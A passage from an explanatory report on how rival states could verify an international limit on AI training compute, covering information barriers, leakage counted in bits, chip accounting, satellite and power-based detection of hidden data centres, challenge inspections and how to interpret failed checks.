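The separate military buildings suggested earlier would avoid this, provided they had their own power supply and no fast data links to the civilian site. Inspectors would check the boundary for cables, since a hidden fibre would let exempt chips join a civilian training run. The cap on exempt chips would still apply.

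Separating military chips from civilian ones has drawbacks. The state needs more chips to do the same work, because neither group of users can use chips the other leaves idle. The rival also learns which building to watch. Satellite images show the building's cooling equipment and power connection, and an analyst can use these to estimate how much computing the armed forces have. A state might therefore accept separation for routine military work but object to it for a programme whose existence is secret.

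### Instruments that show only an answer

Nuclear inspectors have struggled for decades to check objects, such as warheads, that they aren't allowed to look at. The radiation from a warhead shows what it contains, but a detailed measurement also reveals its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

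There are two main kinds of standard. An attribute measurement tests whether the object has certain properties, such as plutonium of weapons quality and more than an agreed mass of it. The two states can negotiate these thresholds openly, but a lump of plutonium that isn't a warhead may pass. A template measurement compares the object with a reference warhead, which is much harder to imitate. Inspectors need to know that the reference is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile, and somebody has to guard the secret recording of it.

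In practice, inspectors have used cruder instruments. Under the INF Treaty, they used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The check worked because inspectors needed to answer only one narrow question about two known missiles.

A training limit suits attribute measurements because whether a run used fewer than X FLOP is a yes-or-no question. A template for AI could be the hash of approved software for serving customers, which would avoid the measurement noise that complicates work with warheads. Agreements about what a model can do would be harder to check privately. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines claims that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory test, and finds limits to how privately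 anyone can check them.

#### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without ever recording the secret. Their method sends neutrons through each object towards a bank of detectors that simply count them. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The host knows that at one position its genuine warhead lets through about 3,000 neutrons. Before the inspection, it secretly loads that detector with 7,000 counts. It does the same at every other position, so that each total should come to 10,000.
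2. The inspectors place the loaded detectors behind the warhead and switch on the neutron source.
3. They read the totals. If the warhead is genuine, every detector shows about 10,000, with random variation of about 100 either way. This tells the inspectors nothing about the design.
4. If the object is a fake that lets through 3,500 neutrons at that position, the total is 10,500, which is far outside the normal variation.

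The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, it must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A host with one honest set and one dishonest set has an even chance of escaping detection. After ten rounds, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

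The method's main advantage is that no computer ever holds the secret. The same group later tested it on arrangements of metal cubes, though no treaty has used it on warheads. The most similar methods in AI are the cryptographic proofs discussed in the previous section, but those have to run on computers.

A proof that convinces an inspector can still reveal private information. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) points out that efficient protocols for proving facts about a dataset can reveal its whole frequency profile, meaning how many entries occur once, how many twice and so on. An agreement should require a stated limit on what each proof reveals, even if the proof's designers call it private.

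#### Equipment that both sides trust

Both sides distrust an information barrier because whoever was last alone with the device could have tampered with it. The host fears that it will store secret information that the inspectors can take home. The inspectors fear that the host has altered it to always show a pass.

The two states could build ten identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host had altered just one, the inspectors would have only a one in ten chance of using it. But the device they used must stay with the host because it may contain the secret, so they can never take it apart. Dismantling the others might also miss a flaw deep inside a chip.

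Vaynman explains that openness about the device doesn't fully solve this, because a state may have to reveal how its sensor works to show that it collects only the agreed data, and how it works can be secret too. Simple tools are easier to explain. Her example is a camera that the states can build at several fixed resolutions, so that they can agree on one and confirm it.

Software has an advantage over human inspectors in keeping secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that both sides can examine a program down to the last byte and make sure it keeps only what it needs, which nobody can do with a person's memory. He describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic ran code that the participants had inspected on private data from more than one organisation.

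A pilot involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, shows how much trust such arrangements still require. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open software was too large a task, so AVERI accepted that outsiders could not inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. An auditor with a contract might accept both conditions, but a rival government could not. The extra computation was less than 5 per cent by Nvidia's measurements, and the main burdens were legal agreements and code review.

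Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on today's confidential computing against the United States or China. He suggests a neutral data centre, overseen by both states, where a program would check the original data against earlier commitments and then test it. The idea comes from Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The centre would need only one set of guards, but it would hold many sites' secrets in one building, and spies would try very hard to get in. Building Cankaya's sealed room at every site would cost more but limit what a single break-in could reveal.

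### Counting leakage in bits

Cryptographers measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. The number of different messages a report could contain limits how much it can reveal.

Take a state with 200 sites that sends its rival one pass or fail per site each week. That makes 200 × 52 = 10,400 reports a year, which can carry at most 10,400 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes. They will normally carry far less, because a report that everyone expects tells them little. If a report passes with probability p, it carries on average

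−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

If each report has a 0.999 probability of being a pass, it carries about 0.0114 bits of information on average. If the results are independent, a year's 10,400 reports carry about 119 bits. About ten of those reports would be failures, and most of the 119 bits describe which sites failed and when.

| Weekly report | Information in a year |
|---|---|
| One national result, "all 200 sites passed" or not | at most 52 bits |
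| Pass or fail for each site | at most 10,400 bits |
| The same, if 99.9% are independent passes | about 119 bits |
| Each site's utilisation in four bands | at most 20,800 bits |
| Each site's utilisation to the nearest per cent | at most about 69,000 bits |

Utilisation is the share of available chip time that a site uses. A figure reported to the nearest per cent has 101 possible values, so each report carries about 6.7 bits. If a site with 10,000 chips went from 55 to 95 per cent for eleven weeks and then fell back, a rival could guess that it had used about 4,000 chips for one training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP, and could guess when the run had finished. Over several years, the reports would show how often a laboratory starts a large run and how long it waits between runs.

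These quantities are tiny compared with the size of a model. At 69,000 bits a year, sending the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 23 million years. But an encryption key is small enough to leak this way, and a 256-bit key can protect a file of any size. If a rival had secretly altered the devices that measure utilisation, each device could send one bit of the key per report by making the last digit of its reading odd or even. Devices at 200 sites could together send the whole key in two weeks, and no reading would be wrong by more than one percentage point.

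With pass-or-fail reports, the altered device would have to produce about 26 false failures in a year, at carefully chosen sites and times, to send the same key. An unaltered system would have about ten failures, so somebody would probably investigate. Negotiators should therefore prefer reports in which every unusual value attracts attention.

Coarse reports make violations harder to detect. If the site with 10,000 chips reports its utilisation to the nearest 10 per cent, rounding can hide the work of up to 500 chips. Those chips would need nearly 16 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 58 days to perform 10^24. States that set a low limit therefore have more reason to require precise reports, which reveal the most.

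#### Why bits do not measure harm

Capping the number of bits limits how much information a channel can carry, but it doesn't measure how valuable that information is to a rival. A one-bit answer to whether a mountain contains a data centre could expose a programme that a state has spent years hiding, while a terabyte of customers' holiday plans would have little military value.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the limit on how open a state can be depends on how much the information it reveals is worth to a rival. A state therefore needs a list of facts that no report may disclose, as well as a limit on the number of bits its reports contain. It should also check for patterns across reports. If failures at three sites always happen in the same weeks, the reports contain fewer bits than they would if the failures were independent, but a rival may infer that the three sites work on one project.

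Filters cannot help when the information needed to confirm compliance is also the information that creates the danger. Vaynman points out that the trade-off is then fixed, as with the location of a military base. The same applies to a data centre's address once inspectors have to go there.

### Combining, storing and asking again

A report that is harmless by itself may reveal more when a rival combines it with what it already knows. Suppose a site reports only that its power use is within a sealed range, and a rival's analyst estimates from a satellite image that the cooling plant removes 14 megawatts of heat. The report gives no number, but the analyst can infer from it that the site is working normally. The analyst can then divide 14 megawatts by 1.4 kilowatts per chip to estimate that 10,000 chips are in ordinary use. Daley warns about combinations like this.

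National totals reveal information in a similar way. If a state reports 1,000,000 chips one quarter and 1,012,000 the next, and satellites show that one site opened in between, the rival can guess that the new site has 12,000 chips. Rounding the public total to the nearest 50,000 would hide this, and the state could keep the exact figure in a sealed declaration for inspectors to test.

These risks grow with time because a rival can store the data. Five years of the precise utilisation reports would fit into about 43 kilobytes, so a rival can keep them indefinitely and reanalyse them as AI systems improve. A treaty can require both states to delete old reports, but neither can prove that it has no other copy. States can enforce limits on retention only for data that never leaves the inspected state or a jointly guarded room. Before sharing any other data, a state should consider whether it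 would accept its rival keeping the data for ever. Delaying reports helps protect secrets that matter less with time, such as the date of a product launch, but it also delays the discovery of cheating.

Even under a pass-or-fail rule, repeating a question with different thresholds can reveal the exact number. If inspectors could ask whether a site had more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the answer, and so on, they could find any number up to a million in 20 questions. The agreement should set the questions and thresholds in advance and count any additional question against a fixed limit.

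*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) builds such a budget into an auditing system. An AI agent inside the protected area of a chip answers an outsider's questions about private code, and the system limits the number of questions. The paper proves that a hostile questioner can extract no more than about 80 bits per session. Four sessions would still be enough to extract a 256-bit key, and weekly sessions at 200 sites would allow 832,000 bits a year, so a useful budget has to cover the whole agreement and run for years.

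The inspecting state also has secrets to protect. If it rejects a declaration because of contradictory satellite data, its rival learns what the satellite can detect. Vaynman cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that governments hesitate to reveal violations for this reason. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) treats a mathematical version of this problem, in which a verifier's decision to accept or reject can leak private data from its own sample. Random inspections give some protection if the schedule allows for both random visits and visits prompted by intelligence, because the rival can't tell them apart.

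### Daley's test for a monitoring system

Daley calls the separation of compliance data from secrets "filterability." In his view, the inspected state must be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see is not enough.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a system for commercial AI services in which data must stay inside a protected environment unless the provider declares the disclosure, and users can then inspect what was released. The inspected state could similarly keep a copy of every message that leaves a monitoring device in a data centre under a training limit. The copy would expose a message that wasn't permitted, but perhaps not a secret hidden in the last digit of a permitted one.

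Daley wants a technical body to state beforehand what each monitoring method can reveal, under explicit assumptions about the attacker, and then to test it against repeated questions and combined sources. He reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, which suggests that engineers can treat leakage as a quantity to test and reduce. He adds that the work does not establish filterability for a whole regime that faces a hostile state, and that whether monitoring of frontier computing can achieve this is conjecture. Even a perfect filter would cover only the agreed channels, since no treaty can control what intelligence services work out from other sources.

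The tests could begin before any treaty. Daley proposes that government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists try out candidate systems in short cycles, starting with separate national exercises if necessary. A team playing the rival could receive a year of simulated reports, along with satellite images and job advertisements, and try to work out which laboratory was training what. If it succeeded, the designers could make the reports less detailed and check how much this reduced the system's ability to detect violations.

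## Looking for chips and sites that were never declared

Inspectors who sample chips from a declared list learn nothing about chips left off it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden cluster, and its inspectors examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong. The chance is still 10 per cent, because a state with a hidden cluster would be just as careful to make sure its declared sites passed inspection.

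The chance of finding hidden sites limits confidence in the whole regime. Suppose inspectors would catch a forbidden run at a declared site 95 per cent of the time, but would find a hidden site only 40 per cent of the time. A state that decided to cheat would use a hidden site, so its chance of being caught would be 40 per cent, and better checks at declared sites would not raise it.

A United Nations brief (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things that states can verify now or soon. That is fair for chips whose owners cooperate. Evidence of undeclared chips has to come from sources that a cheating state doesn't fully control, and the best of these is probably the chip factory.

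### Adding up the chips

An inspecting state can work out how many chips its rival should have and compare the result with the declaration:

unaccounted chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

The table uses invented numbers. Each item has its own margin of error, because some records are missing or false.

| Item | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the country | 3,000,000 | 1% (30,000) |
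| Imported | 2,600,000 | 3.5% (91,000) |
| Exported | 400,000 | 5% (20,000) |
| Destroyed | 200,000 | 10% (20,000) |
| Should remain | 5,000,000 | 2% (100,000) |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 100,000 chips. So even if the state declares 5,000,000 chips and the books balance, about 100,000 could still be missing. If one ministry had falsified all four records in the same direction, the gap could reach 161,000.

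A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, so the 100,000 chips within the margin could carry out three such runs at once. Used together, they could finish one in 29 days, or a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. To rule out a hidden 90-day run with the balance alone, the inspecting state would need a margin below 0.64 per cent for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and below about one chip in 15,500 for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

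Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from imports. Halving the import error would cut the combined margin to about 61,000 chips, while halving the other three errors would cut it only to 93,000.

Nuclear inspectors have the same trouble with plutonium. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and the measurements are accurate to within 1 per cent, they can't rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects, and a factory can count them exactly, but errors enter the paperwork afterwards.

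Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. They consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could also check one company's books against another's. If a type of chip needs eight stacks of memory and its maker bought eight million stacks, the maker should have produced about a million chips.

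These records reveal much about the chip industry, including its output, its customers and the share of chips that fail. The inspecting state needs only the suppliers' cooperation, not its rival's, to get records on chips from Taiwan or South Korea, but it needs China's consent for chips from a Chinese factory. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that any state could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, and they expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. MIRI's *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres, partly because many data centres train no AI.

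### Chips sold before the agreement

Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those that left it years ago. These need a separate count, with its own margin of error, when the agreement begins.

That margin would be large today. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder with more work, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

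Smuggled chips are the hardest part of this search. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high figures is thirteen times the 100,000 chips in the worked example.

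Trade records expose some of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had paid $1.7 million for at least 56 restricted chips, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Trade data can therefore prove that smuggling happens and identify a few of the people involved, but it is a poor way to count the total. Even so, 440 chips are more than a violator needs for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP.

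Banks may notice payments that customs officers miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments have banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. They cite a case in which one bank's report of suspicious payments uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

The Chinese government may not have a full list of the smuggled chips either, since their owners have good reason to hide them. An honest declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. An amnesty for owners who came forward in the first few months would make the declaration more accurate, though it would also show the US government how its export controls had failed.

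If inspectors track every new chip, the number of missing chips stops growing. A million missing chips would be 5 per cent of today's stock but only 1 per cent of a stock of 100 million. Under a training limit, this smaller share is only partly reassuring, because the missing chips could still train as large a model as before, and better algorithms would make a model of that size more capable each year.

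### Heat and electricity

A satellite can see the equipment that cools chips, even though it can't see the chips inside a building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and normally needs an array of cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

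A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in satellite images, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is one public study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

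Satellite detection becomes less reliable below about 10,000 chips, which is awkward for a training limit. A site of that size takes 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a violator in a hurry would need a bigger one, which satellites would probably notice. But 10,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in only three days, and 320 chips can do so in 90 days on less than half a megawatt. Sites that are hard to detect will also be able to do more computing over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so in three years a 10-megawatt site could do four times as much computing.

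Estimates of a site's size from satellite images are rough. Epoch AI calculates power from the number and diameter of cooling fans, and cautions that the result can be wrong by a factor of two depending on fan speed, TechSpot reports. Satellite images could therefore reveal an undeclared data centre but miss 40,000 extra chips in one declared to hold 50,000, so inspectors have to find those chips on routine visits.

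Satellite images work better alongside documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as a useful independent check on permits and company statements, which analysts can't rely on alone. Epoch AI's public map combines images, permits and company statements. In November 2025 it covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media. Epoch AI chose to concentrate on very large sites, so a determined government should be able to find many more sites.

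Power data can narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories do too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. A data centre with only a hundred chips draws 100 kilowatts, which makes it hard to distinguish from any of millions of ordinary customers.

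A state can watch its rival by satellite without consent, so agreeing to satellite monitoring exposes nothing new. Getting utility records takes either consent or espionage, and full access would show a rival how much power every arms factory and naval base uses. The records also wouldn't cover a state that generates its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that a naval reactor can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, more than the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need.

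### People who know

A large hidden project needs engineers, builders, guards and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. All three could start without new technology, but it is unclear how effective they would be.

Intelligence agencies can, in principle, find anything, including a plan to cheat that nobody has yet carried out, and they don't need the rival's consent. But the rival can't check their evidence, and a government that publishes it may lose the source.

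Wasil and colleagues model their whistleblower programme on the US securities regulator's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In 2016, Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people whose evidence led to it later received $83 million. An engineer who exposed a secret state programme would risk prison, and perhaps her family's safety, so money alone would not produce many reports. The other state doesn't have to approve a reward programme, although it can obstruct one.

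The more people who know about a hidden site, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each of them has one chance in a thousand of doing so in a year. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 18 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 63 per cent. A government would pick people it trusted, which would lower both figures, and a small site needs fewer people.

Interviews need consent because inspectors have to meet the staff. The interviews would most likely reveal inconsistencies, such as a team of chip technicians who can't explain where they worked last year. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection could help, but warn that governments could abuse it. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a set of proposals for slowing AI through an agreement between the United States and China, calls for faster work on lie detectors, provided the work is done openly so that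 no single government controls the result.

| Source | What it can find | What it discloses | Consent of the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Chips that never reached a declared site | Output, customers, failure rates | Only for its own companies' records |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Nothing that signing would add | No |
| Power data | Large, steady loads | Electricity use of industry and the military | Yes, for utility records |
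| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Sources, if the inspecting state uses the evidence openly | No |
| Whistleblowers | Locations, purpose and plans | Whatever the informant knows, unless the rules are narrow | No, but the state can obstruct them |
| Staff interviews | Gaps in people's accounts | Staff names and some working methods | Yes |

### Five weak sources together

No single source in the table would reassure a suspicious government, but several together might. Suppose five sources each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site in a year. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is 67 per cent. Over three years, that chance rises to 96 per cent.

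The sources are not independent, though. A small site has few cooling towers, a modest power bill, few suppliers and few staff, so if one source misses it, the others tend to miss it too. Suppose no source can detect half of all possible hidden sites. For each source to have an average 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, it must have a 40 per cent chance of finding one in the detectable half.

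| Share of hidden sites that no source can see | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 96% |
| 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |

The last column is more worrying. Continued searching eventually finds a hidden site if the sources are independent, but it adds almost nothing if they share a blind spot, and a state that knows where the blind spot is will build there. The inspecting state therefore gains more from a source that fails for a different reason than from a better version of one it already has. Satellites can't easily see an underground hall, for instance, but the construction workers who dig it could report it. Agencies also have to avoid counting one tip twice. If an informant's report prompts an analyst to look at a particular valley and find something odd, the image is not wholly separate evidence.

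A fruitless search still gives some reassurance. The government that began with a 10 per cent suspicion could lower it to 3.5 per cent after a year in which five independent sources found nothing. If half of the possible hidden sites were invisible, its suspicion could fall no lower than about 6 per cent.

### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern how much a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to hide. They call this range very uncertain.

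The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 per cent range, and it assumes that Washington carries out the plan competently. It comes from the project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Plan A*. Applied to today's 20.2 million chips, the range is roughly 20,000 to 280,000. At H100 speeds, the smaller number could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months and the larger in about ten days. The AI Futures Project says that its team disagreed on the subject and that it remains substantially uncertain.

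Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two states could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the remaining 1.5 per cent. This is not an estimate of how long a data centre could stay hidden. It also depends on both countries continuing to train better models in the open, as they would under the plan. If a training limit stopped the complying state from improving its models, a hidden project would have less catching up to do and could gain a decisive advantage sooner.

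How long a site needs to stay hidden depends on the limit. If the chance of finding a hidden site is 67 per cent a year, which is optimistic, and the risk is constant, half of all hidden sites would survive for at least seven and a half months. The chance of finding a site during a 90-day run would be 24 per cent, slightly less than the 27 per cent required in one of the earlier invented examples. A site with 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and the chance of finding it in that time would be 8 per cent at the same annual rate. The annual rate for a site that small would be below 67 per cent, because it would be harder to find.

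Building the site takes time too, and the inspecting state may notice the work before any training starts. A state that planned ahead would build it before signing, when nobody had a right to inspect, so negotiators should ask for sales and construction records going back at least a few years.

### Demanding a visit

Satellites and informants produce suspicions, and somebody then has to go and look. A challenge inspection is a visit that one state demands at short notice to a place where it suspects a violation, whether or not the other state has declared it. Two existing treaties provide for something like this, with quite different rules:

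| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any member, about any place in another member's territory | Any member, about an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres |
| Role of the executive council | 31 of its 41 members can stop the visit within 12 hours | 30 of its 51 members must approve the visit within 96 hours |
| Speed | At least 12 hours' notice; inspectors reach the perimeter within 36 hours of landing and go inside within 108 | Inspectors arrive in the country within six days of the request |
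| Penalty for abuse | The council may make the requesting state pay | Payment of costs, and temporary loss of the right to ask or to sit on the council |
| Use | None in the first 25 years | None, because the treaty is not in force |

An inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless a large majority of the council objects, while one under the test-ban treaty needs a majority to agree. The host has no right to refuse a chemical inspection. A state with many allies on the council could therefore block a nuclear inspection far more easily than a chemical one. The United States and China, among others, have still not ratified the test-ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Its inspectors have practised in large field exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan.

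No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the reason is unclear. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations. Governments probably also feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory demand to inspect one of their own sites, and preferred to raise their suspicions in private.

Two rivals without a council would need another way to prevent fishing for secrets. They could give each side a fixed number of challenges a year and restore any challenge that uncovered a violation. Each side would then have to save its challenges for good leads, because random ones are nearly useless against small sites. If a country has 3,000 buildings that could hold a few hundred chips, 20 random challenges have a 0.7 per cent chance of reaching the right one. Some good leads will point to military bases, where the restrictions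 on what visitors see would have to be tightest.

Inspectors have to move faster to find hidden chips than to find evidence of chemical weapons or nuclear tests. A nuclear test leaves radioactive gas that can seep out of the ground for weeks, but one truck can carry away a few hundred chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, a host could keep inspectors out of a building for five days after the first warning. The host must record the vehicles that leave the site, but only from some hours after the inspectors land. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors access within hours, which both governments would find hard to accept on their own territory.

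Inspectors who arrive after the servers are gone may still find heavy power cables and cooling plant, which take much longer to remove. An empty hall with a 14-megawatt supply and no declared purpose would give them strong reason to question the host, though it would not prove that anyone had trained a model there.

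## What to do when a check fails

Most failed checks would be hard to interpret. In a typical case, inspectors would rerun part of the recorded computing work and get a slightly different result. A forged record could explain the mismatch, but so could a faulty chip, a software bug or a technician who had attached the wrong file.

Governments have misread such signs before. In 1975, American analysts examined evidence that the Soviet Union might be blinding US satellites, perhaps with lasers, which could have breached the SALT I agreements. They concluded that several large fires along broken gas pipelines had produced the evidence, according to a State Department report printed with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

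### How much one failure shows

Baker and colleagues list innocent reasons why a repeated computation might not match the original. For example, some models send each token to only a few of their many parts, and the choice can depend on what other requests the chips are handling. An inspector who repeats one request by itself may get a different answer, so she has to repeat the whole group of requests that were processed together.

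Memory errors, for example from cosmic rays, are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one of which found no more than about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other no more than about 30. If inspectors made a million checks a year and each repeated an hour of one chip's work, even the higher rate would cause a false alarm less than once a decade. Other hardware faults would add to this, but most false alarms would probably come from software and record-keeping, where one mistake can make many checks fail at once.

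Suppose one check in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons. A million checks a year would then produce about 100 false alarms, or two a week. If a forbidden run added ten more failures, each failure would have only about a 9 per cent chance of coming from that run.

Inspectors also have to consider how likely a violation was before the check. Suppose a rougher test, such as comparing a site's power use with its declared work, flags 90 per cent of violators but also 10 per cent of compliant sites, and that 5 per cent of sites like this one are breaking the limit. Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 are violating the limit, and 45 of those fail the test. Of the 950 that comply, 95 also fail. A site that fails therefore has about a 32 per cent chance (45 in 140) of being in violation.

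If inspectors run a second, independent test on the 140 sites that failed, about 40.5 violators and 9.5 honest sites fail again, on average. The chance that a site failing both tests is a violator is 81 per cent. If a site passes the second test, the chance falls back to 5 per cent, its level before the first test.

The jump to 81 per cent depends on the second test being independent of the first. If half of the innocent failures come from a lasting fault that also spoils the second test, about 52 honest sites fail twice, and the chance of a violation rises only to 44 per cent. Inspectors should therefore repeat a failed test on different machines, with software written by different people.

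### A ladder of disclosure

At 32 per cent, a government has good reason to ask questions but not to make an accusation. It should start with whichever step reveals the least and could still settle the matter, and go further only if the doubt remains. Baker and colleagues describe a similar progression, from requests for clarification to focused investigations and more intrusive checks. For a training limit, the steps could be:

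| Step | What the inspecting state learns | What ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on other machines | Another pass or fail | A pass, with the fault traced to the first machine or its software |
| Open more records | Whether nearby stretches of work also fail, and perhaps some details of the logs | Records that account for all the chip time in question |
| Interview staff | Names, duties and some working methods | Separate accounts that agree with each other and with the records |
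| Admit a joint team | The equipment, and possibly some code | A fault that the team can reproduce, and a finding that both sides sign |
| Demand a challenge inspection | Whatever the host cannot cover at the suspected place | No sign of unexplained chips, power or cooling |

Inspectors can temporarily test a larger random sample of the suspect site's records in the sealed room, without reading them. Baker and colleagues point out that the expense of such an investigation also gives operators a reason to keep their records in order. If more tests don't settle the question, somebody may have to read the code. The inspected state's own employees could do this first, and the inspecting state's experts only as a last resort, because they would learn the code's secrets.

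Interviews could also expose training methods. The two states could agree on the questions beforehand, so that employees can tell their government if an interviewer presses them for trade secrets.

The ladder keeps routine disclosure low because few innocent failures get past the first steps. If each step clears nine in ten of them, 100 false alarms a year lead to records being opened ten times and one round of interviews. They lead to a joint team visit about once a decade and a challenge inspection about once a century. Without the ladder, a state would have to reveal enough in every routine check to settle any doubt.

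But inspectors will sometimes clear a real violation by mistake. If they wrongly clear one violation in 20 at each of the first four steps, only 81 per cent of the violations that set off an alarm reach the last step. A check that sets off an alarm for 90 per cent of violations then exposes only 73 per cent of them. The lower figure is the one to compare with the required detection level.

The steps also take time, and a site with 10,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, so a violator could finish before diplomats had arranged interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the inspecting state could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. At $2 an hour per H100, a price they use in another calculation, a week's pause at this site would cost about $3.4 million. Pausing after each of the 100 false alarms a year would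 cost about $340 million, compared with $34 million for pausing only after the ten that fail a repeat test. Reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP at the same site would take months, so inspectors could usually investigate without a pause.

### Staged anomalies and convenient breakdowns

If a failed check leads to more disclosure, the inspecting state has a reason to cause failures. It supplies some of the computers in the sealed room and could program one to report a mismatch whenever it ran a job the state wanted to learn about. To prevent this, the agreement could require a second failure on a machine from another supplier before inspectors open any records. A random draw should then decide which further records they test, so that they can't use a false alarm to go straight to the secret they want. The states should also record whose machine reported each mismatch, because a machine that regularly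 reports mismatches others can't reproduce is either faulty or rigged.

The inspected state has the opposite temptation, to blame real violations on malfunctions. If 100 failures a year are normal, chance alone will usually produce anything from 80 to 120, so a violator could add a dozen or more failures without making the national total look odd. Counting failures at each site makes this harder. With 200 similar sites, the average site has one failure every two years, and chance alone would produce five or more failures in a year at any of the sites only about once in 30 years.

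Agreeing in advance on a normal failure rate would help both governments, provided that every failure still has to be explained, even when the total is within that rate. The operator should also have to keep the faulty part for examination.

### When cheating does not pay

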